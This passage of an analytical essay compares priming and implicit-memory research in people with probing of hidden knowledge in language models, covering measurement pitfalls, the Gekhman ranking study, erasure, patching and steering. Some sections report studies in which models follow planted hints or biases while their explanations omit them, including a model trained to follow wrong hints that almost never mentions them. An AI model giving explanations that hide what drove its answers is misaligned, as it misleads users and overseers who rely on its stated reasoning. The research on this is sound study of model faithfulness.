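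In *Number processing outside awareness?*, Zerweck, Kao and colleagues (2021) varied the contrast and duration of the number primes and found no indirect advantage at any level. When the primes were easy to see, the direct test was more sensitive than the indirect one. These results are evidence against the objection that the original experimenters picked the wrong conditions and would have found an advantage with slightly clearer or fainter primes.

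Large effects can be just as misleading. People searching for a T among Ls find it faster in arrangements they have seen before, even when they barely recognise them. The difference reached 466 milliseconds in one condition, but searches there took around 2,500 milliseconds on average, and search times vary a lot depending on where people happen to look first. Meyen, Vadillo and colleagues (2023), in *No evidence for contextual cueing beyond explicit recognition*, reanalysed 20 studies of this effect and found no consistent evidence of an indirect advantage in any of them.

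### Plotting one test against the other

Schmidt, Lee and Wolkersdorfer (2024), in *Functional dissociations versus post-hoc selection*, recommend a plot that separates several easily confused claims. It has the d′ of the direct test on the horizontal axis and the d′ of the indirect test on the vertical axis, with one point for each experimental condition. The two tests are equally sensitive on the diagonal, and the indirect test is more sensitive above it. The points trace a curve as the experimenter changes something, such as how long the prime is visible.

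In a single dissociation, the indirect effect changes while the direct score stays at zero, so the points lie on the vertical axis. Most claims of unconscious perception rely on this pattern. The direct test must detect all the relevant conscious information, because any it misses could be causing the indirect effect. As in the artificial-grammar experiments, the test has to measure the information that drives the effect. It also has to detect very small amounts of that information, which is hard with yes-or-no answers. The test can also miss conscious information if people forget what they saw by the time they answer, or stop trying because the task seems hopeless.

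Showing that the indirect test has an advantage over the direct one is easier to defend than showing that the direct score is zero. The direct score can be above zero, but the direct test must be at least as sensitive to conscious information as the indirect one. Sánchez-Fuenzalida, van Gaal and colleagues (2026) tried seriously to meet this condition in *Evidence for unconscious priming using a Bayesian single-subject approach*. They used arrows as primes and trained six people to report the arrow's direction before comparing the two tests. Each person did more than 3,000 trials of each test.

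All six participants showed an indirect advantage for at least one of the delays between the prime and the mask. Three of them were also at chance on the arrow's direction at a delay where the arrow still affected their reaction times. This is much better evidence than the usual argument provides. On the direct test, the group was at or near chance for the three shortest delays in the first session, after little practice, but above chance for all of them in later sessions. Training may not have caused the improvement, but an untrained participant's failure on the direct test is only weak evidence that the information was unavailable.

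A double dissociation, in which one change moves scores on the two tests in opposite directions, needs the fewest assumptions. With some kinds of mask, for example, a longer delay strengthens the priming effect while making the prime harder to identify. (Neuropsychologists more often use the term for two patients with opposite impairments.) This couldn't happen if both scores rose and fell with a single source of information, even if one test was noisier. A double dissociation therefore shows that there are at least two sources, but not that one of them is unconscious. Schmidt and colleagues describe an experiment in which people rated several aspects of what they saw. As the delay grew, some of these conscious impressions faded while people's accuracy about the prime's shape improved.

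The same plot works for a language model, with the AUC of the margin on the horizontal axis and the AUC of the probe on the vertical axis. A point above the diagonal means the probe is more sensitive than the output under that prompt. A better prompt might move the point to the right, as training did for the people who saw the arrows. A double dissociation would require some change, such as adding irrelevant text, that raises the probe's AUC and lowers the margin's. That would rule out the possibility that the two measure the same quantity with different amounts of noise.

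Unlike the median split, though, a probe is trained on labelled examples, and that alone can easily put it above the diagonal.

### Looking only at the failures

Some psychologists drop participants who identify the primes too well, so that only apparently unaware people remain. Low scores are partly bad luck, so the remaining participants would usually do better on a retest. Their direct score therefore understates how well they can identify the primes, which can make it look as if there is an indirect advantage when there is none. Five of the 15 studies that Meyen and colleagues reanalysed had dropped participants in this way, and those five had some of the largest advantages.

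Other researchers keep only the trials on which people said they saw nothing. In an experiment that Schmidt and colleagues describe, people identified the prime correctly on 59% of the trials to which they gave the lowest visibility rating, compared with 68.8% of all trials. Selecting the low ratings picked out moments when the evidence happened to be weak, which made people look less able to see the primes than they were.

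Researchers make a similar mistake with models when they take the questions a model got wrong and count how often a probe gets them right. Suppose there are 1,000 YES-or-NO questions. On 600 of them the probe and the answer are each right 90% of the time, and on the other 400 each is right 50% of the time. Within each group, their errors are independent. The expected results are:

| | Probe right | Probe wrong |
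|---|---|---|
| **Answer right** | 586 | 154 |
| **Answer wrong** | 154 | 106 |

The probe and the answer both score 74%. The probe is right on 154 of the 260 questions the model gets wrong, or 59%, and the answer is right on the same share of the questions the probe gets wrong. The probe's 59% therefore doesn't show that it reflects more knowledge than the answer does, or that the model has hidden knowledge of the answers to most of the questions it gets wrong.

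The 59% mostly reflects how often the probe and the model fail on the same questions. If all 1,000 questions were equally difficult and the errors were still independent, the probe would be right on 74% of the model's mistakes, even though neither one's overall accuracy would change. To show that the probe is better, researchers have to compare the number of questions only the probe got right with the number only the model got right. Here both numbers are 154. Villuri and colleagues' finding that a probe was right on 63% of the trials their 4B model got wrong is also hard to interpret without the number of trials that only the model got right.

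Such disagreements are common. *Cognitive Dissonance* (2023) examined cases in which probes and models' factual answers differed, and attributed most of them to the probe and the model reaching their predictions in different ways. Some showed what the paper calls heterogeneity, where the probe does better on some questions and the answer on others. Only a few looked like deception.

### Ranking right answers above wrong ones

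Gekhman and colleagues designed their study of hidden knowledge, which includes the Volvo B58 question, to compare the inside and the outside of a model on one scale. For each question they collect a set of correct answers and a set of plausible wrong ones. They then take any method that gives each answer a score, and compute

K = (correct–wrong pairs in which the correct answer scores higher) / (all correct–wrong pairs)

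K is 1 if every correct answer scores above every wrong one. Under this definition, a model has hidden knowledge if a score computed from its internal states has a higher average K than any score computed from its output probabilities. The definition averages over different wordings of each question, but the experiment used only one wording to save resources.

The researchers tested three models from 2023 and 2024, Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B, on about 1,700 questions about who someone is married to, which company makes a product, which record label represents an artist or who wrote a book. Such questions usually have one right answer, which is hard to guess. For each question, a model produced its single most likely answer and 1,000 random samples. Another language model judged which answers were correct, and it was right more than 99% of the time when the researchers checked it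 by hand. If the database's answer wasn't among the samples, which happened for 64% of the questions, they added it.

They used three output measures. The first is the probability that the model would write the answer, which is the product of the probabilities of the answer's tokens. The second adjusts this for length, because longer answers otherwise tend to get lower probabilities. For the third, called P(True), they showed the model the question with a proposed answer, asked whether the answer was correct, and took the probability that the model would say it was. On the Volvo question, the first measure ranked 3 pairs correctly, the second 2, and P(True) 5, compared with 8 for the probe.

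The probe is linear and reads a hidden state that the model computes from a question and a proposed answer. It was trained on 2,000 other questions that the model answers correctly, using the model's own right answer and a sampled wrong answer for each. This pairing was meant to avoid a problem with many probes, which are trained on whatever answers the model gives. Their correct examples come mostly from questions the model can answer, and their wrong examples from questions it can't. Such a probe can learn to detect whether the model can answer a question, which doesn't help in choosing between two answers to the same question.

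The probe had a higher average K than every output measure for all three models and all four kinds of question, and each difference was statistically significant. On average, the probe's score was 40% higher than the best output score, as it would be if the output ranked 50% of the pairs correctly and the probe ranked 70% correctly. This doesn't mean that 40% of the models' knowledge is hidden. The relative gap was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama.

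The most surprising cases are questions the model never answered correctly. For 56% of the questions, all 1,000 samples were wrong. Yet for 9% of all questions, the probe ranked the database's answer above every wrong candidate even though the model had never produced that answer. The figure was 7.2% under a stricter definition, which also required that the model had produced no other version of the right answer and gave the database's answer a probability below 1%. Gekhman and colleagues compare this with having a word on the tip of one's tongue.

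Luck is unlikely to explain all of these cases. The paper's counts imply an average of about 200 different candidates for each question about a spouse, so a random ranking would rarely put the right one first. However, an answer that never appears in 1,000 samples isn't necessarily extremely improbable. An answer with a probability of one in a thousand would be missing about 37% of the time.

### Could a threshold explain the gap?

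The design avoids several errors made in priming research. It uses the same candidates and the same measure for the probe and the output. It also averages over all questions that have both right and wrong candidates, including many that the model answers correctly, so the 40% doesn't come from selecting questions it gets wrong.

A single badly placed threshold can't explain the gap either, because K depends only on the order of the candidates within a question. The one small exception is that K counts a tie as a failure. P(True) gave "Volvo Buses" and "BMW Group" the same score of 0.980, and an AUC would have counted that pair as half correct.

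A bias that differs between candidates can change their order. The probability that a model writes an answer depends on how common the name is and how many ways there are to write it, as well as on whether it is correct. If a model divides its probability among "Volvo", "Volvo Buses" and "Volvo Bus Corporation", each may fall below "BMW". P(True) avoids that problem because the model evaluates each answer separately, but it might still be higher for famous companies. Such a bias works like a separate threshold for each candidate, and none of the three output measures corrects for it.

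The probe can correct for it, because it learns from its training examples which differences between answers to ignore. A fairer comparison would train a second classifier on the same 2,000 questions, giving it only output probabilities and perhaps the length of the answer. This classifier would still count as an output measure under the paper's definition, which requires the probe to beat every possible output measure. Gekhman and colleagues tested three. P(True) was the best in every case, and without it Llama's gap would have been considerably larger. If a better way of asking the model narrowed the gap that much, an even better one might narrow it further.

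The training examples could also have given the probe a shortcut. The correct ones all matched the database's wording exactly, while the wrong ones were sampled at a high temperature, which makes unlikely tokens more common and can produce odd or badly formed names. A probe that learned to score clean, database-style names higher would have an advantage at test time, especially with answers copied from the database. Training a classifier on only the text of the questions and candidates would show how much this matters. The shortcut wouldn't help distinguish the right name from a well-formed wrong one, though, so it probably wouldn't explain the whole gap.

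The answers that the models never produced require more caution because they were selected as failures. An answer missing from 1,000 samples almost always has a lower probability than some wrong answer that appeared. The first output measure is therefore nearly certain to fail on these questions, so we learn little when the probe beats it there. P(True) is the right comparison because, like the probe, it scores an answer that someone else has supplied.

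A practical test in the same paper used each method to choose one answer from the 1,000 samples. The models' single most likely answers were right 21.2% of the time on average. Choosing the sample with the highest output probability raised this to 22.3%, and choosing with the probe raised it to 23.7%. For Gemma, which had the largest hidden-knowledge gap, the probe scored 23.7% and output probability 23.2%. Adding the database's answer to the list raised the probe's average to 32.0%, but that requires already having the right answer.

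So the probe ranks answers better than three reasonable output measures, and an overall threshold doesn't explain the difference. The study doesn't show that the output probabilities lack the information these measures miss, because nobody trained an output measure to extract it.

### When the probe gets 1,600 examples and the model gets four

*Structured but Silent*, from October 2026, compares probes with models' answers when asked to classify a request on three questions: whether it needs outside information, whether it needs calculation or reasoning, and whether it would change something in the world. "What is Cristiano Ronaldo's current club?" needs only outside information. Working out a tip and adding the total to an expense report needs a calculation and changes a record.

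Probes on four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters got all three labels right for 92.5% to 94.8% of 920 test requests. The models themselves, given the definitions and four examples, did so for 54.3% to 69.5%. Both figures are accuracies on the same requests, so they can be compared directly. Selection isn't a problem either, because the paper reports both how often only the probe was right and how often only the model's stated answer was right. For Llama, these were 29.6% and 3.6% of the requests.

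The probes were trained on 1,600 labelled requests, while the models were given only four examples. Those may not make the labelling conventions clear, and a model can't be expected to guess them. For instance, "Find a hotel" is labelled as changing nothing, even if the user plainly intends to book one. The paper acknowledges that the probes and the models had different kinds of access, and that other prompts might get the same labels from the models.

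The paper's own baselines suggest that most of the gap between the probe and the stated answers could come from training on the labels. Classifiers trained on the same 1,600 examples, but given only the text of the requests and none of the models' hidden states, scored 83.3% to 86.0%. Like the probe, they did far better than the models' stated answers. For Llama, the best text classifier beat the stated answers by 18 points, and the probe beat them by 26.

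The probes did find information that these classifiers missed. On 220 requests with misleading wording, such as a question about a report titled "Current Stock" that already contains the answer, the probes got all three labels right 58% to 62% of the time, and the text classifiers 36% to 39%. This is evidence that the hidden states contain useful information about the request, but it doesn't show that the models' outputs lack it. The comparison with the models' answers counts only the labels they stated, so a badly placed threshold could also have lowered the models' scores. Researchers could check this by recording the logits for each label and fitting thresholds on the same 1,600 requests. If the models' accuracy then came close to the probes', the information was in the output too.

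## Implicit memory and whether the information affects behaviour

A probe can be more accurate than every measure of a model's output and still detect information that has no effect on what the model does. This problem hardly arises with implicit memory in people, because psychologists infer implicit memory from behaviour. If an experience had no effect on a patient's later behaviour, they would not say that the patient had an implicit memory of it.

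### Fragmented words and word beginnings

Doctors described implicit memory long before anyone tested it. In 1889 Sergei Korsakoff wrote about a patient with severe amnesia he had given an electric shock. The patient didn't remember any shocks, but when Korsakoff showed him the case that held the apparatus, he said that Korsakoff had probably come to electrify him. Schacter (1987), in *Implicit Memory*, also recounts Édouard Claparède's report of a woman who refused to shake his hand after he had pricked her with a pin, although she didn't remember the pin.

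Warrington and Weiskrantz (1968), in *New Method of Testing Long-term Retention with Special Reference to Amnesic Patients*, noted that amnesic patients keep a normal attention span and their other intellectual abilities, but their scores on tests of recent memory drop sharply within minutes. *Implicit Memory* (Roediger, 1990) describes an experiment that Warrington and Weiskrantz published in 1970. They showed words to four patients, three with Korsakoff's syndrome and one who had lost part of a temporal lobe in surgery, and to 16 people without brain damage.

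In two of their tests, participants either recalled as many of the words as they could or picked them out from a mixture of old and new words, and the patients did worse than the controls on both. The other two tests used incomplete words, with either every letter degraded or only the first three letters shown, such as TAB for TABLE. Warrington and Weiskrantz chose words that people couldn't identify from these cues unless they had studied them. The patients benefited from having seen the words about as much as the controls did. The controls were slightly ahead with the three-letter stems, but the difference wasn't significant.

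Other researchers used similar cues and sometimes found that patients did worse than controls. In 1984, Peter Graf, Larry Squire and George Mandler showed that this depended on the instructions. They gave both groups word stems. The patients did worse when told to use the stems to remember words from the list, but showed a similar amount of priming to controls when asked for the first word that came to mind. Howard Gardner and colleagues had found the same thing in 1973 with categories as cues, but few people noticed.

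Warrington and Weiskrantz observed that their patients often didn't remember any list and treated the incomplete words as a guessing game. Guessing probably helped them, because it only requires TABLE to come to mind more easily than TABLET, while remembering the list also requires knowing that TABLE was on it.

Changing the test instructions can reveal a memory only if the experience left one. In *Impaired Implicit Memory for Gist Information in Amnesia*, Verfaellie, Page and colleagues gave patients with amnesia lists of words related to a theme word that was not on the list, such as "bed", "rest" and "dream" for "sleep". The patients had normal priming but poor cued recall for the words they had seen, and were impaired under both instructions for the missing theme words.

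### Faces that patients cannot recognise

Patients with prosopagnosia show similar effects on different tasks. Andrew Young, Edward de Haan and colleagues worked with a patient who could only guess which of two faces was famous. But when he judged whether two photographs showed the same face, he was faster if the face was famous, just as healthy people are. He was also slower to learn a wrong name for a famous face than the right one. A photograph of Prince Charles made him respond faster to the name of Princess Diana, as Schacter reports.

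These results show more than the rise in skin conductance at a correct name, because here the unrecognised face changed how well the patient did a task. But the same researchers also found a patient who showed no sign of covert recognition, so a failure to recognise faces is not by itself evidence that the person recognises them covertly.

### Hints that the explanation leaves out

The best counterpart of priming in a language model is a hint that changes its answer but doesn't appear in its explanation. In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 multiple-choice questions and asked them to reason before answering. Some prompts included worked examples in which the right answer was always (A), and in others the user suggested a wrong answer. Accuracy fell by as much as 36 points. The researchers read 426 explanations for answers that followed the bias, and only one mentioned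 it.

Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic ran a similar test in 2025 on models trained to write long reasoning before they answer. They used six kinds of hint, including a suggestion from the user and an answer hidden in the question's metadata. When a hint changed the model's answer to the one it pointed to, they checked whether the reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning did so 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1's 39%. In another experiment, they rewarded a model during training for following hints to wrong answers. It learned to follow them on more than 99% of prompts, but in five of the six training environments it mentioned them less than 2% of the time.

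Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, measured the effect of one sentence saying that an expert had settled on a particular answer, which was always wrong. Each of 2,116 questions appeared once with the sentence and once without it. The sentence raised the rate at which models chose that answer by 68.3 percentage points for Qwen3-1.7B, 63.8 for Llama-3.2-3B and 65.0 for Qwen3-8B. When asked to explain their choice, three of the four models in the study attributed it to the expert in at most 1.8% of cases, and the fourth did so in 6.4%.

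Without the sentence, the models already chose the named wrong option about 22% of the time. With it, the smallest model chose that option about 90% of the time, so in roughly a quarter of those cases it might have given the same answer anyway. Accurate explanations would therefore mention the expert in about three quarters of those cases, far more than 1.8%.

The model studies differ from the amnesia studies in two ways. The hint is still in the prompt when the model explains itself, so the model can't have lost it in the way a patient loses the list. Also, a model that doesn't mention the hint may still be able to report it. Experimenters ask patients directly whether they saw the words, while the models in these studies were free to mention the hint but weren't asked about it. Asking "Did the expert's opinion influence you?" would be closer to a direct test, but the model could answer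 yes because people usually listen to experts, without detecting any influence on its own answer.

Eftekharizadeh adds that the text alone is not enough to tell what happened inside the model. The computation that produces the explanation may not use the hint, or the hint may influence the explanation without the model naming it.

### Separating deliberate from automatic influence

Healthy people who complete the stem TAB may realise that some answers come from the earlier list and start trying to remember it. Experimenters try to prevent this by presenting the stems as a filler task and testing only a few studied words. Even so, a stem can remind someone of the list when they aren't trying to remember it. Schacter pointed out that this would be involuntary but fully conscious memory.

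In 1991 Larry Jacoby proposed a way to estimate both influences instead of trying to eliminate one. People study a list and then complete word stems under two instructions. Under the inclusion instruction, they try to use a word from the list, and if they can't remember one, they give the first word that comes to mind. Under the exclusion instruction, they must give a word that was not on the list.

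Let R be the probability that someone recollects the studied word, and A the probability that it comes to mind automatically. With the inclusion instruction, either is enough to produce the word. With the exclusion instruction, people produce it only if it comes to mind and they don't recollect that it was on the list. If R and A are independent,

inclusion = R + A(1 − R)

exclusion = A(1 − R)

Suppose people give the studied word for 60% of stems under inclusion and 30% under exclusion. Then

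R = 0.60 − 0.30 = 0.30

A = 0.30 / (1 − 0.30) = 0.43

A, here 0.43, includes words that people would have given without seeing the list. If people who haven't studied the list complete 25% of such stems with its words, the list accounts for only 0.18 of the 0.43.

In 1993, Jacoby, Jeffrey Toth and Andrew Yonelinas used the method to compare people who studied words with full attention and people who studied them while doing another task. Divided attention reduced the estimate of recollection to about zero but left the estimate of automatic memory almost unchanged. An ordinary stem-completion test would have mixed the two kinds of memory.

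#### The independence assumption

The estimate of A depends heavily on whether the two influences are independent. If x is the probability that a word is both recollected and automatically available, the equations become

inclusion = R + A − x

exclusion = A − x

R is still 0.30, because x cancels when we subtract one score from the other. But A is now 0.30 + x, and x can be anything from 0 to 0.30. If recollection and automatic retrieval never occur together, A is 0.30. If they are independent, it is 0.43. Steve Joordens and Philip Merikle argued in 1993 that every recollected word might also come to mind automatically, which would make A 0.60. The same two scores can therefore give estimates of A that differ by a factor of two.

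Tim Curran and Douglas Hintzman reported in 1995 that longer study raised the estimate of recollection but lowered the estimate of automatic memory. It would be odd if studying a word for longer made it less likely to come to mind. They thought that some words are easier both to recollect and to produce automatically, so the formula underestimates automatic memory because it assumes the two are independent. The error grows as people recollect more words. Jacoby and colleagues replied that the participants had probably produced a word first and then checked whether they recognised it, a strategy the equations weren't meant for. Either way, an experimenter has to know how people did the task before interpreting the estimates.

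#### "Do not use this" as an instruction to a model

Researchers can easily give a model both instructions, and unlike a person, it can take the second test without remembering the first. But a fair exclusion test is hard to design. The literal equivalent would be "Do not choose the option that the expert named." A capable model will nearly always comply, because it can find that option in the prompt. Exclusion and A would then both be close to zero, even if the expert's opinion strongly affected the model's ordinary answers.

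"Ignore the expert's opinion" is a better instruction because it doesn't forbid the named answer. A model that follows it should choose that answer about as often as it would without a hint, which is about 22% of the time on Eftekharizadeh's questions. A much higher rate would show that the hint still affects the model despite the instruction. A much lower rate would suggest that the model avoids the answer, perhaps because the instruction implies that the expert is wrong. We shouldn't put the rate into Jacoby's equations in either case, because they assume that people reject every word they recollect from the list.

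A closer comparison would use something the model learned in training. Researchers could train a copy of a model on a list of words, then give it word stems to complete without showing it the list, and ask it to avoid words from that training. A copy not trained on the list would provide the baseline. Like Jacoby's participants, the trained copy could produce a word without being able to identify where it came from.

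### Patterns that can be decoded but may do nothing

Researchers identify priming and the use of unmentioned hints by their effects on behaviour. A probe result shows that researchers can decode information from a model's internal activity, so its closest human counterpart is information decoded from brain activity, whether or not the person's behaviour depends on it.

In 2007, Mark Williams, Sabin Dang and Nancy Kanwisher scanned people who were sorting shapes into categories and sometimes making mistakes. They could decode the category from activity in both retinotopic cortex, where neighbouring points represent neighbouring places in the visual field, and the lateral occipital complex, an area involved in recognising objects. But only the pattern in the lateral occipital complex was stronger when people answered correctly than when they answered incorrectly. The researchers concluded that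 people's answers draw on some decodable patterns, while others may play no part in the task.

When a probe finds the right answer to a question that a model gets wrong, researchers often call it hidden knowledge. Williams and colleagues found something similar in people, a pattern that was just as clear when they made mistakes, and took this as a sign that the pattern might not affect behaviour. Both interpretations can be true, but if the information doesn't affect behaviour, it is harder to defend saying that the model "knows" the answer.

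Comparing right and wrong answers can't establish that information is unused, though. Retinotopic cortex may represent a shape equally well on every trial, with the mistakes arising later, yet people who lose the primary visual cortex, which is part of it, become blind or have blindsight. Early layers of a model could likewise contain the same information about a question whether the answer turns out right or wrong, and still be essential to both answers. In models, researchers can also change the information and see whether the output changes.

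### Erasing, swapping and steering

#### Erasing a property

In 2021 Yanai Elazar and colleagues used a method they named "amnesic probing" to remove properties, such as a word's part of speech, from the hidden states of BERT, a model that predicts missing words. Removing the part of a hidden state that lies along one probe's weights may leave the property readable in other directions, so they trained a new probe after each removal and removed its direction too, until a linear probe could do no better than guess the most common label. They then ran the rest of the model on the altered states and measured how much its predictions changed.

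A probe's accuracy poorly predicted how much BERT's predictions depended on a property. Removing part-of-speech information made the predictions much worse, but removing information about where phrases begin and end barely affected them, even though probes could read that information well.

Erasure may also damage unrelated processing. For some properties, the procedure removed hundreds of the 768 directions in BERT's hidden states, so Elazar and colleagues compared it with removing the same number of random directions. This control is important but imperfect, because the directions a probe selects may contain more of the information the model uses for other purposes than random directions do. They may also contain information about correlated properties. In Klein's training biographies of surgeons and nurses, for example, erasing gender would remove some information about occupation. If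 erasure doesn't change the output, the property may have survived in a nonlinear form, or later layers may have recomputed it from other words in the text.

#### Swapping states

If copying a hidden state from a text about Rome into the model's processing of a prompt about Paris makes the model write about Rome, the model can evidently use something in that state.

Inserting almost any foreign state can disturb the output. Suppose inserting the Rome state raises the margin for "Rome" over "Paris" by 2.0, and inserting a state from an unrelated text raises it by 1.5. Most of the change then has nothing to do with Rome. Eftekharizadeh recommends reporting the part due to Rome separately from the general disturbance, using both a neutral text of the same length and a text that names a different answer as comparisons.

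His own study tested whether the information about the expert's answer also affects a model's later explanation. He tried locating the responsible components, swapping states between the answer and the explanation, and finding a direction that predicts which option the expert named. None of these methods passed its control in the three main models. In the most promising case, the direction predicted the option very accurately (R² = 0.95), and intervening on it had a larger effect than intervening on a random direction of similar geometry. But a direction fitted by the same procedure to scrambled labels reproduced 61% to 76% of that effect. Most of the effect was therefore nonspecific, which the comparison with random directions alone would not have shown.

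A fourth model passed one of the tests, but the real intervention and its control had changed the hidden states by different amounts. The prompts also differed both in which option the expert named and in whether that option matched the model's answer, so either difference could have caused the effect. Eftekharizadeh doesn't conclude that the hint has no effect on the explanations. A failed test applies only to the states and layers the intervention changed, and the information could affect the explanation by another route.

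#### Steering

Steering adds a multiple of a direction to the hidden state to test whether a push towards a property changes the model's behaviour in the way that property should. In *Representation Without Control*, Walsh and Barkett (2026) used steering to study a finding about gambling. People who are behind tend to take more risk before they settle the loss, perhaps hoping to get back to even, and less risk afterwards.

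Walsh and Barkett gave Gemma 3 4B pairs of scenarios that differed in whether a gain or loss was still open or already settled. Using 756 pairs, they computed a direction at layer 18 by subtracting the average hidden state for open scenarios from the average for settled ones. The settled scenario scored higher along this direction in 91.1% of another 756 pairs, and in 80.6% of 324 pairs that asked the model to choose a wager or an investment risk.

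They then steered the model at several strengths on the 648 prompts in those 324 pairs, where wagers could range from 1 to 1,000 Swiss francs. The median change in wager was zero in every condition. The average wager rose by 7 francs when the model was steered towards "settled" at a strength of 50, and by 12 francs when it was steered towards "open" at the same strength. If the direction controlled risk, one of these should have raised wagers and the other lowered them. The distance between paired prompts along the direction also did not predict the difference in their wagers (r = 0.07) or risk ratings (r = 0.001).

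A separate check makes the negative result less informative. When the researchers asked the model to label each scenario as settled or open, a push of 100 towards "settled" raised the share of "settled" labels only from 14.0% to 19.8%. The intervention therefore had little effect even on a judgment that ought to depend directly on the information. A push too weak to matter wouldn't produce a reversal, so the lack of one doesn't rule out a weak push, though Walsh and Barkett argue that it does. The experiment covered one model and one layer, and only 473 to 483 of the 648 prompts remained in each comparison because many answers didn't follow the required format.

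The model's wagers also didn't follow the human pattern, so settled losses may have had no effect on them for the direction to control. A steering test is much more convincing if researchers first show that the behaviour depends on the information in the prompt and that steering can change something closely related to it.

The model's labels are informative even without a working intervention. Across three steering conditions, it called 16.9% of settled accounts "settled", and 13.7% of open ones. That is a d′ of only about 0.14, so its strong preference for "open" doesn't explain its near-chance performance. Some of the prompts contained the instructions twice, which may have lowered the scores. If the result holds up, though, the information was decodable but barely showed in the model's direct answers and had no demonstrated effect on its wagers. In amnesic patients, only the ability to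 report the information is missing, and their priming scores show that it still affects what they do.

Even a successful steering experiment may show only what a model could do with the information, not what it normally does, because adding a large enough vector can force the model into states that no ordinary text produces. Erasure is better suited to testing whether ordinary behaviour depends on the information. Swapping uses states that the model has produced itself, but inserting a state from one text into the processing of another can still create an unnatural mixture.

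### Whether use without report needs two stores

A single memory store may explain why information can affect a person's behaviour when the person can't report it. Several simulations show that one store can produce much the same behaviour as two separate systems would if amnesia destroyed the conscious one and left the unconscious one intact.

#### A damaged face network

Farah and Wallace had already used a damaged face network to show that some ability can survive without an intact hidden store. In *Dissociated overt and covert recognition as an emergent property*, Farah, O'Reilly and Vecera (1993) built a simple network that linked faces to names and to other information about people, then damaged the part that processed faces. The damaged network could no longer name most of the faces, but it still showed covert recognition on three tasks. It relearned correct names faster than incorrect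 ones, it processed familiar faces faster than unfamiliar ones, and faces sped up its judgments about related names.

The network stored what it had learned only in the strengths of its connections, and the remaining connections still favoured correct combinations. This preference was too weak for the network to settle on a name without retraining, but strong enough to help it relearn correct names faster.

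Patients could still have a healthy face system that has lost its connection to the rest of the brain. In *Understanding covert recognition*, Burton, Young and colleagues reproduced the results of a patient called PH by changing only one set of connections in a different model of face recognition. The face units stayed intact, which is closer to a lost connection than to a damaged face system. Since both kinds of damage can produce covert recognition, we can't tell from behaviour alone which one a patient has.

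#### One memory signal

A similar argument applies to amnesia. Berry, Kessels and colleagues, in *A Single-System Model Predicts Recognition Memory and Repetition Priming in Amnesia*, assume that each item has a single memory strength, f, which is higher on average if the person has seen the item before. Different noise then affects the two tests:

recognition signal = f + noise(r)

identification level = b − s·f + noise(p)

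A person says "old" if the recognition signal exceeds a threshold. In the identification test, a picture becomes clearer in up to ten steps, and a lower identification level means the person named the picture sooner. The constants b and s convert memory strength, f, into steps. If the identification test is very noisy, a drop in f can greatly impair recognition with little visible effect on priming.

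Berry and colleagues tested 24 patients with Korsakoff's syndrome, far more than most studies of amnesia include, and 24 controls. Participants saw 40 photographs of objects and judged whether each object was larger than a shoebox. Later they identified 40 old and 40 new objects as the pictures became clearer in steps, and said whether each had appeared before. Recognition d′ was 1.00 for the patients and 2.64 for the controls. Priming, measured by how much earlier participants named old objects than new ones, was 0.35 steps for the patients and 0.68 for the controls. The groups differed by 2.69 standard deviations in recognition and 0.53 in priming, and the model with one signal produced differences of 2.27 and 0.51.

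The patients also identified objects faster when they went on to call them old, even when the objects were new. A single signal explains this better than two unrelated signals, which don't predict it, because an object that happens to have a high f will be both easier to identify and more likely to seem familiar.

An experiment with four patients and 16 controls, as in the 1970 study, would detect a difference of 0.53 standard deviations only about one time in seven with an ordinary t test. Finding "no significant difference" in such a small group therefore can't establish that priming is normal. Similarly, *Age effects on explicit and implicit memory* argues that priming declines in healthy ageing, though less than recognition does, and that single studies rarely find the decline because they have too few participants and unreliable measures.

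People tend to show more priming for items whose source they remember, such as where each item appeared on the screen. Lange and Berry (2021), in *Explaining the association between repetition priming and source memory*, found that this link persisted when participants couldn't make recognition judgments and weakened when they couldn't use the speed of identification as a clue. Researchers have explained such links with a single memory signal, but two separate memory stores would also produce them if memorable items left strong traces in both.

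#### The case for more than one

The patients in Berry's study showed less priming than the controls, but the difference was significant only on a one-tailed test (p = 0.036). It became marginal (p = 0.07) when the researchers excluded people who had never given one of the four kinds of recognition response. A model with two correlated signals fitted the pooled data about as well as a one-signal model, although the one-signal model fitted individuals' data better. Defenders of two systems can also argue that the controls showed more priming because they deliberately remembered some of the pictures. Berry and colleagues think this unlikely, since nobody had seen the fragmented versions during the study phase.

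The hardest case for them, as they acknowledge, is a patient, E.P., who had normal priming but no measurable recognition. If a single signal, f, drives both, normal priming requires a normal f, which should also produce at least some recognition. Three of their own patients had recognition scores at or near chance and priming of 0.59 steps, close to the controls' 0.68. The model predicted slightly more recognition and less priming than these three showed, but the results didn't clearly favour either account.

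Other patients show the opposite pattern, with poor priming and good recognition after damage to the occipital lobe. Berry (2008) notes that Annette Kinder and David Shanks reproduced both patterns in a network with one memory representation. This was possible because damage can affect what the network perceives as well as what it learns. A double dissociation like this requires something besides memory strength to vary, but it doesn't prove that there are two separate memory stores.

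Roediger has another explanation that doesn't depend on separate systems. He thinks people do better on a test when it requires the same kind of processing as the original experience. In an experiment by Jacoby, students either read a word such as COLD by itself or produced it from the cue "hot". They were later better at recognising the words they had produced, but better at identifying briefly flashed words if they had read them. Identifying a flashed word resembles reading it earlier, whereas remembering that a word appeared earlier benefits from having thought about its meaning.

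A language model can use a hint without mentioning it even if a single representation of the hint affects both its answer and its explanation. A weak signal may be enough to change the answer, while the explanation has to put the hint into words when many other reasons would also be plausible. Researchers can test for a shared representation by weakening the relevant part of the hidden states in small steps and recording how often the model follows the hint and how often it says it did. If the representation is shared, both rates should fall, though not necessarily at the same speed. If one intervention reliably stops the model from reporting the hint but leaves the hint's influence on the answer intact, and another does the reverse, the report and the influence probably depend on different components. The experiment requires a model that reports following hints often enough for a drop to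 be measurable, which rules out most of the models in Eftekharizadeh's study.

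## Tip-of-the-tongue states and whether a cue brings the answer out

People have a word on the tip of their tongue about once a week and find it before the episode ends about half the time, according to *A Review of the Tip-of-the-Tongue Experience* (Brown, 1991). They may also get it at once if someone tells them how it begins. Success after a small hint suggests that the word was already in memory, but a hint can also help someone guess a word that was never stored. Both explanations are also possible when a language model answers a question wrongly and then gets it right with some help, though researchers have begun to conclude that such models had the answer stored all along.

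### Searching for "sextant"

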